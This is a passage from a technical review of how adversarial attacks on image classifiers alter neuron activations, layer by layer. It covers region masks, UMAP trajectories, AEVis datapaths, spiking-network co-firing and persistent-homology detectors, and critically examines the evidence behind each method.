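The clean half of this contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because adding neurons to a cluster can only enlarge the union of their masks and shrink the intersection. If 36 masks each covered a random 10% of the image, their union would cover about 98% of it, while the union of three would cover 27%. Even if 35 neurons responded to the face, one that responded to the background could empty the intersection, and a few large masks would then be enough to produce the clean result in the table. A map of how many masks cover each pixel would distinguish this from real variety. The attacked intersection is harder to explain by cluster size, since 36 unrelated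 masks would rarely share a region unless each covered most of the image, but it could still follow from the choice of masks for the clustering.

The move to the feet also can't explain the error by itself. After pooling, the final layer has no information about where in the image the neuron responded. If neuron 403 responds as strongly to the feet as to the face, its contributions to the "cat" and "dog" scores don't change.

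Li and colleagues do have further evidence that the move is systematic. Neuron 403 responded to the face in most of the other clean cat images they displayed, and to the feet or lower body in most of their attacked versions. In dog images attacked to be classified as cats, its response moved from the feet to the face. This fits their suggestion that the neuron responds to the face in cats and the feet in dogs, and that the attack makes it respond to a cat as it would to a dog.

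### The plane: the same wheels through another neuron

In the second case, the attack makes the network classify a plane as a car, and the band gap identifies one neuron at each end of the ranking. Neuron 476 responds to the wheels and tail of the clean plane but not to anything in the attacked version. Neuron 214 does not respond to the clean plane but responds to the wheels in the attacked version. When the attack makes the network classify cars as planes, the two neurons swap roles. Li and colleagues argue that the network therefore still detects wheels in the attacked plane, but through a neuron that counts towards "car".

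Part of this pattern holds for any successful attack. Let $a_j$ and $a'_j$ be neuron $j$'s pooled activation before and after the attack, and let $w_{yj}$ and $w_{tj}$ be its weights to the true and wrong classes. The true class has the higher score before the attack and the lower one afterwards, so

$$\sum_j (w_{tj} - w_{yj})(a'_j - a_j) > 0.$$

To change "plane" to "car", an attack must raise the activation of some neurons that favour "car" or lower that of some that favour "plane". It is more informative that both neurons respond to wheels, which suggests that the attack uses something already in the picture. In a similar example from *HINT* (2022), PGD makes a classifier label a coffee mug as a bird, and the "bird" region is the mug's only pointed shape. In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019), an attack changes an image's label from airliner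 to seashore. Late in the network, the response to the airplane falls and the response to a beach rises, while an earlier layer detects blue in both versions because sky and sea are both blue.

Clustering the 512 neurons on the clean plane image gave one cluster of 28 that all responded to the body and wheels, one of 17 that all responded to the sky above the plane, and the cluster of 95 with empty masks. Li and colleagues call these 95 "dead" and exclude them because they capture nothing from the image. Excluding them is risky in a study of attacks, as is excluding neurons that never vary on clean images. Neuron 214 also captures nothing from this clean image, so it was probably one of the 95, yet it is one of the two neurons Li and colleagues use to explain the error.

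### What two experts thought

Li and colleagues showed the system to two research scientists who work on adversarial attacks and did not coauthor the paper. In sessions of about 90 minutes each, the team guided the scientists through cases it had already worked out, paused for comments, and finished with a think-aloud discussion and an open interview.

Both experts liked the system. One agreed with focusing on the last layer and, after seeing the wheel example, wanted to retrain the network with the wheels masked so that it would learn other features of cars. The other proposed pasting a car's wheels onto a plane to see how the network responds, which would test the explanation directly. He also suspected that wheels might reliably distinguish cars from cats, even if not from planes, and that a different attack might make different neurons vulnerable.

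In these sessions, experts found that the explanations made sense and suggested useful experiments. The sessions didn't test whether the explanations were correct, because the experts saw finished cases and never had to tell a true explanation from a false one. The intruder test for NeuroCartography's groups was stricter because it measured how often people accepted a neuron that didn't belong.

### From a few images to a general claim

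The evidence that neurons go wrong in the same way comes from one cluster of 36 neurons, 7% of the layer, on one of 8,200 attacked images. Li and colleagues found this cluster by choosing a pair of classes, then the image with the smallest perturbation, then a neuron whose mask overlapped the vulnerable area, and finally a branch of the tree containing that neuron. The vulnerable area covered the face and feet, so a neuron chosen this way was likely to respond to one or the other. Li and colleagues also selected their three cases from Places365, a set of scene photographs, starting with images whose class probabilities had changed most. In one, the predicted class changes from cockpit to airplane cabin and a neuron's response moves from the instrument panel to the window. These cases show such moves outside CIFAR-10, but only in single neurons or pairs, not clusters. Li and colleagues describe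 their analysis as mainly based on single images and leave patterns over many images to future work.

Other studies differ on how much regions move. Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, used Grad-CAM, which combines all of a layer's maps into one, weighting each by its effect on a class score. In their CIFAR-10 examples, PGD left the map for the predicted class in the same part of the image, while an attack that changed only a few pixels moved it towards or away from those pixels. The PGD result is compatible with the plane case, where the region stays on the wheels and a different neuron responds to it. *Can the state of relevant neurons in a deep neural networks serve* combined Grad-CAM maps for smaller sets of neurons. In its examples, the maps changed most for neurons relevant to the same class on both clean and attacked images.

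*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports evidence against a simple shared pattern. For each neuron in a late layer of VGG-16, it collected the 1% of images that activated the neuron most, 500 clean and 5,000 attacked. The clean images shared recognisable content, but the attacked ones generally did not. Li and colleagues' attacked cat images were all classified as dogs, so the neurons' consistent shift to the feet may hold only for that pair of classes.

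Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, compared Grad-CAM maps over whole test sets, not just examples. They concluded that attacks tend to move the highlighted region only slightly, though the shift varies widely between images. Because each map describes a whole layer, the maps can't show whether individual neurons converge on the same region.

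A test of that claim could start with images drawn at random from every class. *DiffGradCAM* (2025), a study of such maps, used five from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For every image, the researcher would compute masks for all the neurons on the clean version, the attacked version and a version with the perturbation's values shuffled among the pixels. Each mask should cover the same share of the image, say 20%, so that a change in activation strength doesn't change the overlap. Neurons that are silent on any of the three versions need a separate count. If $D$ neurons remain, their average overlap on clean image $i$ is

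$$O_i = \frac{2}{D(D-1)} \sum_{j<k} \text{IoU}(M_{ij}, M_{ik}),$$

where $M_{ij}$ is neuron $j$'s mask on image $i$. Random masks of this size would give about 0.11. If attacks make neurons err alike, the overlap should be higher on the attacked version than on both the clean and the shuffled ones, with each image counted as one observation.

An average over the whole layer could hide convergence within a few clusters. To check for this, a researcher can average the overlap between each pair of neurons over half of the clean images, cluster the neurons by the result, and then measure how the attack changes the overlap within each cluster on the other half. The attacked masks would then have no influence on the clusters. Reporting the result separately for each pair of true and wrong classes would show whether cats attacked into dogs are typical.

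## At which layer does an attacked input part from the original?

Region masks describe the last convolutional layer, but the perturbation has already passed through every earlier layer. To find where the change begins, researchers run the clean and attacked versions of an image through the network, compare their activations layer by layer, and inspect the neurons near the layer where the activations diverge. Most of these methods group inputs, so they can locate a layer without identifying any group of neurons.

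### Drawing one image as a line

Cantareira and colleagues use UMAP to compute an input trajectory, which has one number per layer. UMAP finds each image's nearest neighbours and places the images along a single dimension so that neighbours stay close together. An image's position is the height of its line at that layer. If UMAP ran separately on each layer, it could put one class at the top in one layer and at the bottom in the next, and every line would seem to jump. To prevent this, Cantareira and colleagues add an alignment constraint that keeps each cluster of images at a similar height from layer to layer. Only the gaps between lines are meaningful, not the heights themselves.

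They draw the clean and attacked lines over a background of ordinary images, coloured by class. The background shows which class the attacked version is approaching, whereas the distance between the two versions would show only that they had separated. That distance would also be hard to compare across layers, which differ in their number of neurons and the size of their activations.

### From "0" to "9"

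The first example is a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. It has four convolutional layers, with 4, 8, 16 and 32 neurons, and is 99% accurate. Cantareira and colleagues used 2,000 training images as the background and attacked each of them with 100 steps of PGD, with a budget of 0.3 and a step size of 0.075. Accuracy on the attacked images was 1.6%.

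One of these images is a "0" that the network labels "9" after the attack. Its clean and attacked lines run close together up to the second convolutional layer, then separate sharply between the second and the third. By the fourth, the attacked line is among the nines. Cantareira and colleagues saw a similar pattern in all their experiments. The clean and attacked versions may differ in the first layers, where some neurons respond to the perturbation itself, but they look fairly similar in the middle of the network and then suddenly diverge.

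The break also appears in the neurons' maximum activations, which change markedly for only one of the eight neurons in the second layer but for many of the 16 in the third. There, the clean digit tends to produce stronger responses than the attacked digit at the lower left and weaker ones at the centre right. Cantareira and colleagues suggest that the attack weakens responses to curves, which count towards "0", and strengthens responses to branching vertical strokes, which count towards "9".

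They then compared each neuron's change under attack with the difference between its average activations on zeros and nines. Neurons 0, 11, 13 and 14 changed as expected from this difference. Neurons 5, 6 and 7 also changed a lot, but apparently without affecting the choice between "0" and "9".

Four matching neurons are weak evidence of a pattern, because if each of the 16 neurons rose or fell at random, about eight would move in the direction of the class difference. The claim about neurons 5, 6 and 7 is untested, because Cantareira and colleagues didn't switch them off. A neuron with similar averages on zeros and nines can still affect the prediction if the next layer combines its output with those of other neurons.

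### From panda to kelpie

The second example is a 157-layer version of MobileNet V2, an ImageNet classifier. It recognises a photograph of a giant panda with 93% confidence. After 200 steps of PGD, with the same budget and step size as before, it labels the picture "kelpie", a breed of dog, with 99% confidence.

The network has too many layers to draw at once, so Cantareira and colleagues began with 11 spread through it. They used 2,000 images of king penguins, eagles, golden retrievers, giant pandas and kelpies as the background. The lines for the original and attacked inputs stay close through the first half of the network and separate between the ends of blocks 14 and 15 (a block is a short sequence of layers). When all the layers of block 15 are drawn, the lines clearly separate at one of its convolutional layers.

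Cantareira and colleagues selected the 20 neurons in that layer that changed most. Four of these also had high total activations and visibly different maps. Neurons 34 and 143 respond more strongly to the clean panda, and neurons 89 and 152 to the attacked one. Large changes are expected in neurons selected for them. It is more informative that the layer's most active neurons hardly changed, and that many of the 20 differ at the centre of the picture.

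Neurons before block 15 must already respond differently to the two versions, because block 15 computes its output entirely from the output of block 14, and identical inputs would give identical outputs. Block 15 makes the difference large enough to see. A defence aimed only at block 15 would therefore miss the earlier neurons that passed the perturbation on.

The budget also seems large for a photograph, though Cantareira and colleagues don't state the norm or the pixel scale. If they used the max norm on pixel values between 0 and 1, each value could change by up to 76 of 255 steps, more than nine times the budget that Li and colleagues used. An input changed by a weaker attack might separate from the original at a different layer.

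### Could the projection create the break?

UMAP mainly preserves neighbourhoods, so it can make a steady drift look like a jump. Suppose an attacked "0" lies 15%, 30%, 45%, 60% and 75% of the way from the zeros to the nines at five successive layers. Its nearest neighbours are zeros at the first three layers and nines at the last two. A layout that places images next to their neighbours would show a sudden break between the third and fourth layers, even though the image moved by the same amount from each layer to the next.

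Reducing the activations to one dimension also distorts distances. Three classes that are equally far from one another can't be equally far apart on a line. If each outer class is one unit from the middle class, the outer two are two units apart. A move between the outer classes would then look twice as long as a move from either one to the middle, and the order in which UMAP placed the classes would determine which moves looked longest.

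Even an accurate projection could mislead, because the layer where an attacked input diverges may depend on the pair of classes as much as on the attack. In the digit network, many ones already form a group at the second convolutional layer, but fours and nines separate properly only at the fourth, so an attacked four can't visibly join the nines before then. The choice of background images matters too. Cantareira and colleagues found that 1,000 random images gave much the same trajectories as a full small dataset, but for ImageNet they had to choose a few relevant classes.

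The break is probably at least partly real, though. The alignment constraint makes accidental jumps less likely, and the comparison of maximum activations, which doesn't use UMAP, also found far more change in the third layer than in the second. This comparison supports the location of the break in one image, but not its sharpness.

### AEVis: comparing the neurons a prediction needs

AEVis is a visual tool that locates a diverging layer without a projection. Liu, Liu and colleagues introduced it in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), and Cao, Liu and colleagues extended it in a 2020 paper of the same title. (This Cao is not the first author of *NeurFlow*.) To group neurons, AEVis looks for the smallest set of channels that is enough to preserve the network's prediction for each image or set of images. These channels and their connections form a datapath.

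Liu and colleagues chose this rule because the most active neurons aren't always the ones that matter. In a photograph of a sheepdog with a ball, the most active channel detected the ball, but the datapath included channels for the dog's head and ears instead. The 2018 version also uses k-means within each layer to cluster channels with similar activations, but only to make the display less crowded.

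The main example is a picture of a panda that ResNet101, a 101-layer ImageNet classifier, labels as a guenon monkey after an attack. An expert who had helped to design the tool compared 11 clean panda images with their attacked versions, all of which the network labelled "guenon". The cosine similarity between the two sets of activations was almost 1 in the early layers, dropped sharply at one layer, and kept falling towards 0 in later layers.

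Some neurons in the early layers may have changed despite the high similarity there, because a few very active neurons can mask a change in a less active one. If three neurons respond (10, 10, 1) to a clean image and (10, 10, 3) to the attacked version, the cosine similarity is 0.99, although the third neuron's activation has tripled.

At the layer where the similarity dropped, the channel that changed most normally detects a black patch like a panda's ear. It responded to the clean pandas but not to the attacked ones. In the next layer, a channel for panda faces also failed to respond. Another channel detected a monkey's face in the top right corner of the attacked picture, where a dark strip lies between two bright ones.

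### Datapaths that differ by chance

Two channels can detect the same thing, so an image can have several equally good datapaths. Cao and colleagues extracted two datapaths for one deer image from a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, and each contained a different channel that detected a deer's head. If one datapath had come from a clean image and the other from its attacked version, they would seem to diverge even though both channels detect the same feature.

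The 2020 version therefore favours datapaths that share channels. It extracts them one image at a time. For image $x^i$, it chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for each channel, collected in the list $z^i$, to minimise

$$\big(p(x^i)-p(x^i;z^i)\big)^2+\lambda|z^i|+\gamma\sum_{j<i}\|z^j-z^i\|_2 .$$

Here $p(x^i)$ is the network's normal prediction, and $p(x^i;z^i)$ is its prediction when each channel's activation is multiplied by its weight. The term with $\lambda$ keeps the datapath small. The term with $\gamma$, which the 2018 version did not have, penalises differences from the datapaths of the images already processed.

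The penalty reduces accidental differences, but it also makes shared channels weaker evidence because it favors sharing. With a large enough $\gamma$, even unrelated images could get similar datapaths. A difference that persists despite the penalty is stronger evidence.

Cao and colleagues tested whether an attacked image's datapath moves away from that of its clean version and towards that of a clean image from the wrong class. At each layer, they took the attacked datapath's distance to the clean version's datapath and subtracted its distance to the wrong-class image's datapath. They counted the pattern as present if this difference rose at each of the last eight layers and was highest at the end. They attacked ResNet-101 with an iterative version of FGSM with momentum, which carries over part of each step's direction to the next.

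On images from 100 classes, the pattern appeared in 4.2% of comparisons with the most similar wrong-class image, compared with 1.1% for an earlier method. The pattern is rare but more common than expected by chance, since eight rises in a row would occur about 0.4% of the time if each layer's value were equally likely to rise or fall. The low rate doesn't rule out an abrupt break, because the test rejects any trajectory that dips or levels off at any point in the last eight layers.

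The comparison also doesn't show that the new datapaths are more accurate. Cao and colleagues had no correct datapaths to compare with, so they scored each method by how often it found the expected pattern. A method that tended to create this pattern itself would also score well.

They reanalysed the panda with the same expert, who this time traced the missing ear to an earlier layer, where a channel for boundaries between black and white responded to the clean panda but not to the attacked one. He also traced the monkey's face back to a channel for animals' eyes, which detected a small eye-like spot in the attacked picture. The layer where the difference becomes obvious can thus be later than the layer where it begins, so researchers need to state which they mean.

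Some attacked images have no clear layer at which they join the wrong class. Liu and colleagues ran the attacked panda through VGG-16, a network the attack hadn't used. VGG-16 labelled it a beagle with a probability of only 0.46, compared with 0.75 to 1 for real beagles. They found no obvious merging point and attributed this to the low probability. The kelpie in MobileNet V2, with a probability of 0.99, had moved much further into the wrong class.

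### Nearer to the wrong class, or farther away?

*Can the state of relevant neurons in a deep neural networks serve* found that attacked images can lie close to the centre of their target class. The network was a DenseNet, and the attack was JSMA, which changes the pixels that most influence the prediction. The result also held when the distance measure included every neuron. With a random selection of neurons, the distances no longer distinguished the classes well, so the result depends on which neurons the measure includes.

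The method groups images by class and combines neurons from all layers into one list, so it can't locate the layer where an attacked image approaches the wrong class. A separate classifier could distinguish attacked images from clean ones using only neurons relevant to the predicted class under both conditions. Its accuracy ranged from 88% to 96%, depending on the attack and the number of neurons.

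In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks Through Neural Activations*, Annett, Andersen and colleagues (2021) seem to report the opposite. They also group inputs by class, but measure distances separately at each layer, after using UMAP to reduce the activations to two dimensions. Clean images tended to move closer to the centre of their predicted class in later layers, while attacked images tended to move away from the centre of theirs.

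Different attacks, networks and measures could explain some of this contrast. Scale could explain more, because Annett and colleagues also found that class centres spread apart in later layers. Suppose two centres are 4 units apart at one layer and 12 units apart at a later one. An attacked image halfway between them at the earlier layer is 2 units from the wrong class's centre. If it is two-thirds of the way to that centre at the later layer, it is 4 units away. Its distance has doubled, although it has moved closer relative to the gap between the classes.

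Measuring the image's position along the line between the two centres avoids this problem:

$$t_l = \frac{(h'_l - c_{y,l})\cdot(c_{w,l}-c_{y,l})}{\|c_{w,l}-c_{y,l}\|^2}.$$

Here $h'_l$ is the attacked image's list of activations at layer $l$, and $c_{y,l}$ and $c_{w,l}$ are the centres of the true and wrong classes. The position $t_l$ is 0 at the true class's centre and 1 at the wrong one's. In the example, it rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Because $t_l$ uses the full activations, it can also test without UMAP whether the change is abrupt, which would produce one large rise, or steady, which would produce many small ones. The position is unreliable in early layers if the two centres nearly coincide. It also ignores movement at right angles to the line through the centres, so researchers should also report the image's distance from that line.

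### Layers as sets of clusters

A researcher can group the images at each layer into clusters and record which cluster an image belongs to, instead of following its exact position. *Visualizing and Analyzing the Topology of Neuron Activations in Deep Adversarial Training* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) does this with mapper graphs. Each node is a cluster of images with similar activations, and an edge joins two clusters that share images. Because the clusters can overlap, a chain of linked nodes can represent a gradual transition that separate clusters would hide.

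Zhou and colleagues found that, in networks under adversarial training, stronger attacks made images harder to distinguish by their activations, which lowered accuracy. This suggests that an attack may also succeed by making the groups less distinct, rather than by moving one image from a clear group of pandas to a clear group of dogs. In that case, there may be no single layer at which the image switches groups.

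*Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) uses k-means to cluster images by their activations at selected layers. An image's path is the list of its clusters, one per layer, such as 2→5→1. If a changed version of the image has the path 2→5→3, the two paths match at the first two layers and differ at the last. Path agreement is the average share of matching layers over a set of images. It was 96% under Gaussian noise for a network that sorts photographs of faces by hair colour.

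An image can change cluster before its predicted class changes, so a fall in path agreement might be an early sign of errors, visible before accuracy drops. Kroeger and Bindschaedler report that the paths reveal such drift in a network's activations, but they tested this with Gaussian noise and geometric changes to the images, not adversarial attacks. Unlike random noise, an attack pushes activations towards an error, so 96% agreement under noise doesn't predict the agreement under attack.

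Another experiment by Kroeger and Bindschaedler shows how the number of clusters affects where paths seem to part. They trained a network on cats and dogs, usually adding a red patch to the cats and a blue one to the dogs. The network learned to rely on the patches, and its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 54% when the colours were random. They divided three layers into two clusters each and the last layer into three. Most images with red patches followed the path 1→0→0→0. A mixed set of 847 images with patches of many colours followed 1→0→0→2, so they seem to part from the red ones only at the last layer, which has a third cluster.

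The earlier layers may have separated them too. With only two clusters, one mainly for red and one for blue, an image with a green patch had to join one of them. An attacked image's activations could likewise move a long way without leaving their cluster, or cross a boundary after a tiny change. Repeating the analysis with different numbers of clusters would show whether the paths still diverge at the same layer.

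## Does an attack change which neurons fire together?

Following an attacked input through the layers shows where its activations change, but not whether neurons still rise and fall together. An attack can change how strongly neurons respond without changing their dependence on one another, or do the reverse. Take two neurons and their responses to two cat images and two dog images, in that order:

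| Condition | First neuron | Second neuron | Averages | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 8, 8, 2, 2 | 6, 6, 0, 0 | 5 and 3 | 1 |
| Attack 1 | 4, 4, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 2.5 and 1.5 | 1 |
| Attack 2 | 8, 8, 2, 2 | 6, 0, 6, 0 | 5 and 3 | 0 |
| Attack 3 | 2, 2, 8, 8 | 0, 0, 6, 6 | 5 and 3 | 1 |

Attack 1 halves every response and leaves the Pearson correlation at 1. Attack 2 keeps both neurons' average responses the same but removes the correlation, so the first neuron's response no longer helps to predict the second's. Attack 3 swaps the responses to the cat and dog images. This changes neither the averages nor the correlation, but the network would probably misclassify all four images, so a stable correlation doesn't show that an attack has failed.

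### Counting coincident spikes

*Rare Events, Real Signals* examines this kind of dependence in a spiking version of ResNet18 with 16 convolutional layers. The network is 72.18% accurate on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. It processes each image for four time steps, and at each step a neuron either fires or doesn't. Over the 10,000 test images, each neuron therefore produces a list of 40,000 ones and zeros, called its spike train.

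Most entries in the list are zero. An active neuron fires about 0.072 times per image on average, or roughly 720 times over the whole test set. The researchers excluded neurons that fired less than 0.01 times per image, about 9.5% of those they sampled, which left roughly 7,500 per layer. Like other rules that exclude inactive neurons, this one would remove any neurons that fire only under attack.

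To compare two spike trains, the researchers used the spike time tiling coefficient (STTC), which is the average of two scores, one for each neuron. Neuron A's score is

$$S_A = \frac{P_A - T_B}{1 - P_A T_B}.$$

$P_A$ is the share of neuron A's spikes that coincide with a spike of neuron B, and $T_B$ is the share of all time steps in which B fires. Swapping the neurons gives $P_B$, $T_A$ and neuron B's score, $S_B$. The STTC is the average of the two scores, $(S_A + S_B)/2$. In biological recordings, two spikes count as coincident if they fall within a chosen time window. Timing in an artificial network is exact, so here the spikes had to fall in the same time step.

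Suppose A and B each fire in 800 of the 40,000 steps, so $T_A$ and $T_B$ are both 0.02. If they fired independently, we would expect 16 coincidences, which gives an STTC of 0. With 160 coincidences, $P_A$ and $P_B$ are both 0.2 and the STTC is about 0.18.

The STTC depends less on firing rates than Pearson correlation does. If neuron A fires 100 times, neuron B fires 1,600 times, and B fires whenever A does, the STTC is 0.53 and the Pearson correlation is 0.25. But like Pearson correlation, the STTC is close to zero for sparse neurons that are never active together. If each fires 800 times, their STTC is −0.02.

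### From pairs to groups

Chance coincidences also produce small positive values, so the researchers built a null model for each pair. They shifted a spike train by a random number of steps, moving the end of the list round to the beginning, and recomputed the STTC. The shift preserves the number of spikes and most of their spacing but breaks the match between the two neurons. After 150 shifts, they calculated

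$$z = \frac{\text{STTC}_{\text{observed}} - \text{mean of the shifted values}}{\text{standard deviation of the shifted values}}$$

and counted the pair as functionally connected if $z$ was above 4.

If the shifted values follow a normal distribution, about one in 30,000 unrelated pairs passes this test. Two layers of 7,500 neurons form about 56 million pairs, so chance would produce around 1,800 connections. The study found millions, with about 7.8% of pairs passing between the first and second layers, 7% between the eighth and ninth, and 13.9% between the fifteenth and sixteenth. 150 shifts are too few to check whether rare values follow a normal distribution, but errors in that assumption could hardly explain such a large gap.

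A weak correlation can still have a high $z$. With this many time steps, a correlation of roughly 0.02 to 0.04 is enough to pass, and the researchers describe the correlations as weak.

A neuron's group, which the study calls its first-order functionally connected group, consists of all the neurons in the previous layer that have a significant positive connection with it. Unlike k-means groups, these groups overlap, because every neuron has its own. The members also don't have to resemble one another, since each only has to correlate with the same target neuron. At the rates above, a typical group in the early layers has more than 500 members, and one for a neuron in the last layer has about 1,000.

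Some neurons in a group feed the target neuron directly through the convolutional filter. Others have no direct connection to it and correlate with it for another reason, such as responding to features that often appear in the same images. Being in the group therefore doesn't show that a neuron influences the target. In the last pair of layers, the two kinds of neuron contribute about equally.

### The response curve

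At each time step, the researchers counted how many members of a group fired. They call this count the group's co-firing. For each count, they calculated the probability that the target neuron fired. Plotting these probabilities against the counts gives the target's response curve.

Many curves have the shape of a ReLU, flat at first and then rising in a straight line. On clean images, the rise begins on average only in the top 8% of co-firing events, when about 16% of the group fires at once. In a group of 500, the target neuron would stay almost silent until about 80 members fired together. In the last layer, these rare events also carry the most information about the image. The more members fire, the more likely the image belongs to the target neuron's preferred class or a similar one.

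The rise is expected, because the researchers selected members that fire together with the target. The flat section and the straight rise are more informative. Classifiers given exactly which members had fired predicted whether the target fires only slightly better than classifiers given just the number, so a simple count loses little information, at least on clean images.

The researchers also checked the curves on four batches of test images and found that the slopes hardly changed. They describe these batches as held out, but they chose the groups using the full test set, which includes all four. The check therefore shows that the slopes don't depend on a few images, but not that new images would produce the same groups.

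### What FGSM changes

The researchers kept the groups from the clean images and remeasured the response curves on FGSM images from 30 of the 100 classes. The perturbations had a size of 4, presumably on the 0–255 scale, since they were too small to see. The curves kept broadly the same shape, but individual slopes changed by an amount that depended on how informative a neuron's firing is about the class.

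The study measures this with mutual information:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

$X$ is whether the neuron fires, and $Y$ is the class of the image. $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about whether the neuron fires, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the class is known. A neuron that fires equally often for every class has zero mutual information with the class.

Neurons with high mutual information had nearly the same slopes on clean and attacked images in all the layers examined. The slopes of neurons with low mutual information varied much more, especially in the early and middle layers. In the last layer, the neurons with high mutual information also had the largest groups. The researchers suggest that combining many inputs averages out the perturbation, and they attribute the network's lower accuracy to noisy information from neurons with smaller groups.

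The difference between informative and uninformative neurons could also come from how often they fire. Mutual information can't exceed $H(X)$, so a neuron that rarely fires will always score low. If it fires on 1% of images, its maximum is 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for a neuron that fires on half of them. Its slope is also estimated from few spikes, so it is less precise and would vary more between any two sets of images, attacked or not. Comparing slopes between two clean batches, separately for neurons with high and low mutual information, would show how much of the variation this imprecision explains.

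The slope can also change because of the group's activity alone, even if the target's dependence on the group stays the same. The study calculates the slope by dividing the rise in the target's firing probability by the share of co-firing events over which it happens. If the probability rises from 0 to 0.8 over the top 8% of events, the slope is 10. If an attack then makes large events half as common but the target responds to events of each size as before, the same rise covers the top 4%, and the slope becomes 20.

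The researchers also excluded neurons whose curves didn't fit a ReLU well ($R^2$ of 0.8 or less). In the check on clean batches, the same rule removed 2,424 neurons from the early pair of layers, 5,946 from the middle pair (about four-fifths of the active neurons sampled there) and 11 from the last. The rule also removes any neuron whose curve an attack distorts so badly that a ReLU no longer fits, so the remaining slopes could make the network look more stable than it is.

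### "Disrupted" or preserved?

*Rare Events, Real Signals* states in its abstract that noise or adversarial perturbations disrupt the response profiles, particularly in early and intermediate layers, but reports in its results section that response curves under FGSM follow trends similar to those on clean images. Both descriptions are defensible because the typical curve is still flat at first and then rises, while individual neurons' curves in the earlier layers change in slope and in where they start to rise.

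The abstract also puts two very different conditions in one sentence. The noisy images are

$$X' = 0.1X + 0.9U,$$

where $U$ is random noise between 0 and 1. Nine-tenths of each picture is noise. Firing rates fell substantially, large co-firing events became rarer, and those that remained mostly occurred on images unrelated to the neuron's preferred class. Under FGSM, by contrast, informative neurons in the last layer stayed relatively informative. "Disrupted" fits the noise results much better than the FGSM ones.

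The noise was much stronger than the attack, so the experiment doesn't show whether FGSM changes the response curves more than random noise of the same size would.

The method also doesn't directly test whether different neurons fire together under attack. The researchers measured how each target responded to its original group, but didn't recompute the groups on attacked images. If two neurons began to fire together only under attack, this method would miss them. A direct test would calculate the STTC for every pair of neurons on clean and attacked images, then compare the difference with the difference between two sets of clean images.

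### Shuffling the weights

To test whether the groups depend on what the network has learned, the researchers shuffled the trained weights within each layer and repeated the analysis. In the early and middle layers, the distribution of STTC values and the share of significant pairs stayed largely the same. But the characteristic response curves disappeared, and the deeper layers no longer formed coherent groups.

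Many of the significant correlations therefore don't require learning. Neighbouring parts of a photograph tend to be alike, and convolutional neurons with overlapping inputs often fire together even if their weights are random. The circular shifts can't detect this because they test only whether two neurons are independent. A researcher who wants to show that an attack breaks *learned* groups needs the shuffled network as a second null model.

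The loss of the response curves is harder to interpret, because shuffling also silenced most of the network. Apparently fewer than 40% of the neurons remained active in the early pair of layers and fewer than 10% in the middle pair. Some curves may have vanished because the neurons hardly fired. Rescaling the shuffled weights to restore the original firing rates would separate the effect of shuffling from the effect of low firing.

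### A detector without a score

The researchers also built a detector for attacked images that uses the groups' co-firing. This time they identified the groups on 10,000 training images. They then recorded spike trains for the clean and FGSM versions of the test set and trained a logistic regression on co-firing statistics to distinguish the two.

The study reports no accuracy for this detector in the main text or the appendix. The appendix describes testing it on other kinds of distortion and other test set sizes as ongoing work. The detector is therefore only a proposal so far, and the study used only one attack, FGSM.

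### Persistent homology, with five edges

Earlier detectors described a graph's shape instead of counting co-firings. They used persistent homology, which records how the pieces and holes of a graph appear and disappear as the threshold for including a connection changes. This avoids choosing a single threshold.

Suppose four neurons, p, q, r and s, have connections of different strengths. We start with no edges and lower the threshold, adding each neuron along with its first edge:

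| Threshold | New edge | Separate pieces | Holes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | p–q | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | r–s | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | q–r | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | s–p | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | p–r | 1 | 0 |

The piece r–s appears at 0.8 and merges with the older piece p–q at 0.5, so its lifetime is 0.3. At 0.4, the four neurons form a ring with a hole. At 0.2, the last edge divides the ring into two triangles, which this method counts as filled, so the hole disappears after a lifetime of 0.2.

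A persistence diagram plots each feature's appearance against its disappearance. Features with long lifetimes are less likely to be noise, since a small change in the strengths wouldn't remove them. To compare two diagrams, researchers match their points and add up how far the points would have to move, which gives the Wasserstein distance.

The diagram doesn't show which neurons are involved. Four other neurons with connections of the same five strengths in the same arrangement would have an identical diagram, so an attack that moved activity from one set of neurons to another could leave the diagram unchanged.

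### One graph for each image

Gebhart and Schrater (2017), in *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, built a separate graph for every input. The weight of the edge from neuron $u$ to neuron $v$ in the next layer is

$$\phi(u,v) = |w_{uv} h_u|,$$

where $h_u$ is the activation of $u$ on that image and $w_{uv}$ is the trained weight between the two. An edge is strong if $u$ sends a large signal to $v$, whether it excites or suppresses it. This isn't functional connectivity, because a correlation needs many inputs and these graphs need only one. The advantage is that a detector can assess a single image.

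Gebhart and Schrater's network had one convolutional layer and two fully connected ones, and was 98.7% accurate on MNIST digits. To keep the computation manageable, they used only the strongest 1% of edges in each layer. They then kept the subgraphs whose lifetime exceeded a threshold $\lambda$. Most of their rules use these subgraphs instead of persistence diagrams, because the diagrams don't identify neurons.

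The attack was the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for the smallest change, in Euclidean distance, that produces a chosen wrong class. A setting $\kappa$ controls by how much the wrong class's score must beat the others. At $\kappa = 0$ the wrong class only just wins, and at $\kappa = 20$ it wins by a wide margin, which took about twice as large a perturbation. For each setting, Gebhart and Schrater attacked 50 images towards each of the nine wrong digits and tested the detector on the resulting 450 attacked images and 450 clean ones. The best accuracies of their four rules were:

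| Feature that identifies an attacked image | $\kappa = 0$ | $\kappa = 20$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its subgraph best matches a class other than the predicted one | 86.4% | 92.5% |
| Its subgraph matches all the classes unusually well | 88.5% | 93.8% |
| Its subgraph has an unusual average edge weight | 93.1% | 95.0% |
| Its subgraph has unusually many edges | 96.9% | 98.4% |

The last rule flagged every attacked image at $\kappa = 20$, but it also flagged 14 of the 450 clean ones, or about 3%. Even that rate would be a problem if attacks were rare, because with one attack per thousand inputs there would be about 31 false alarms for every attack.

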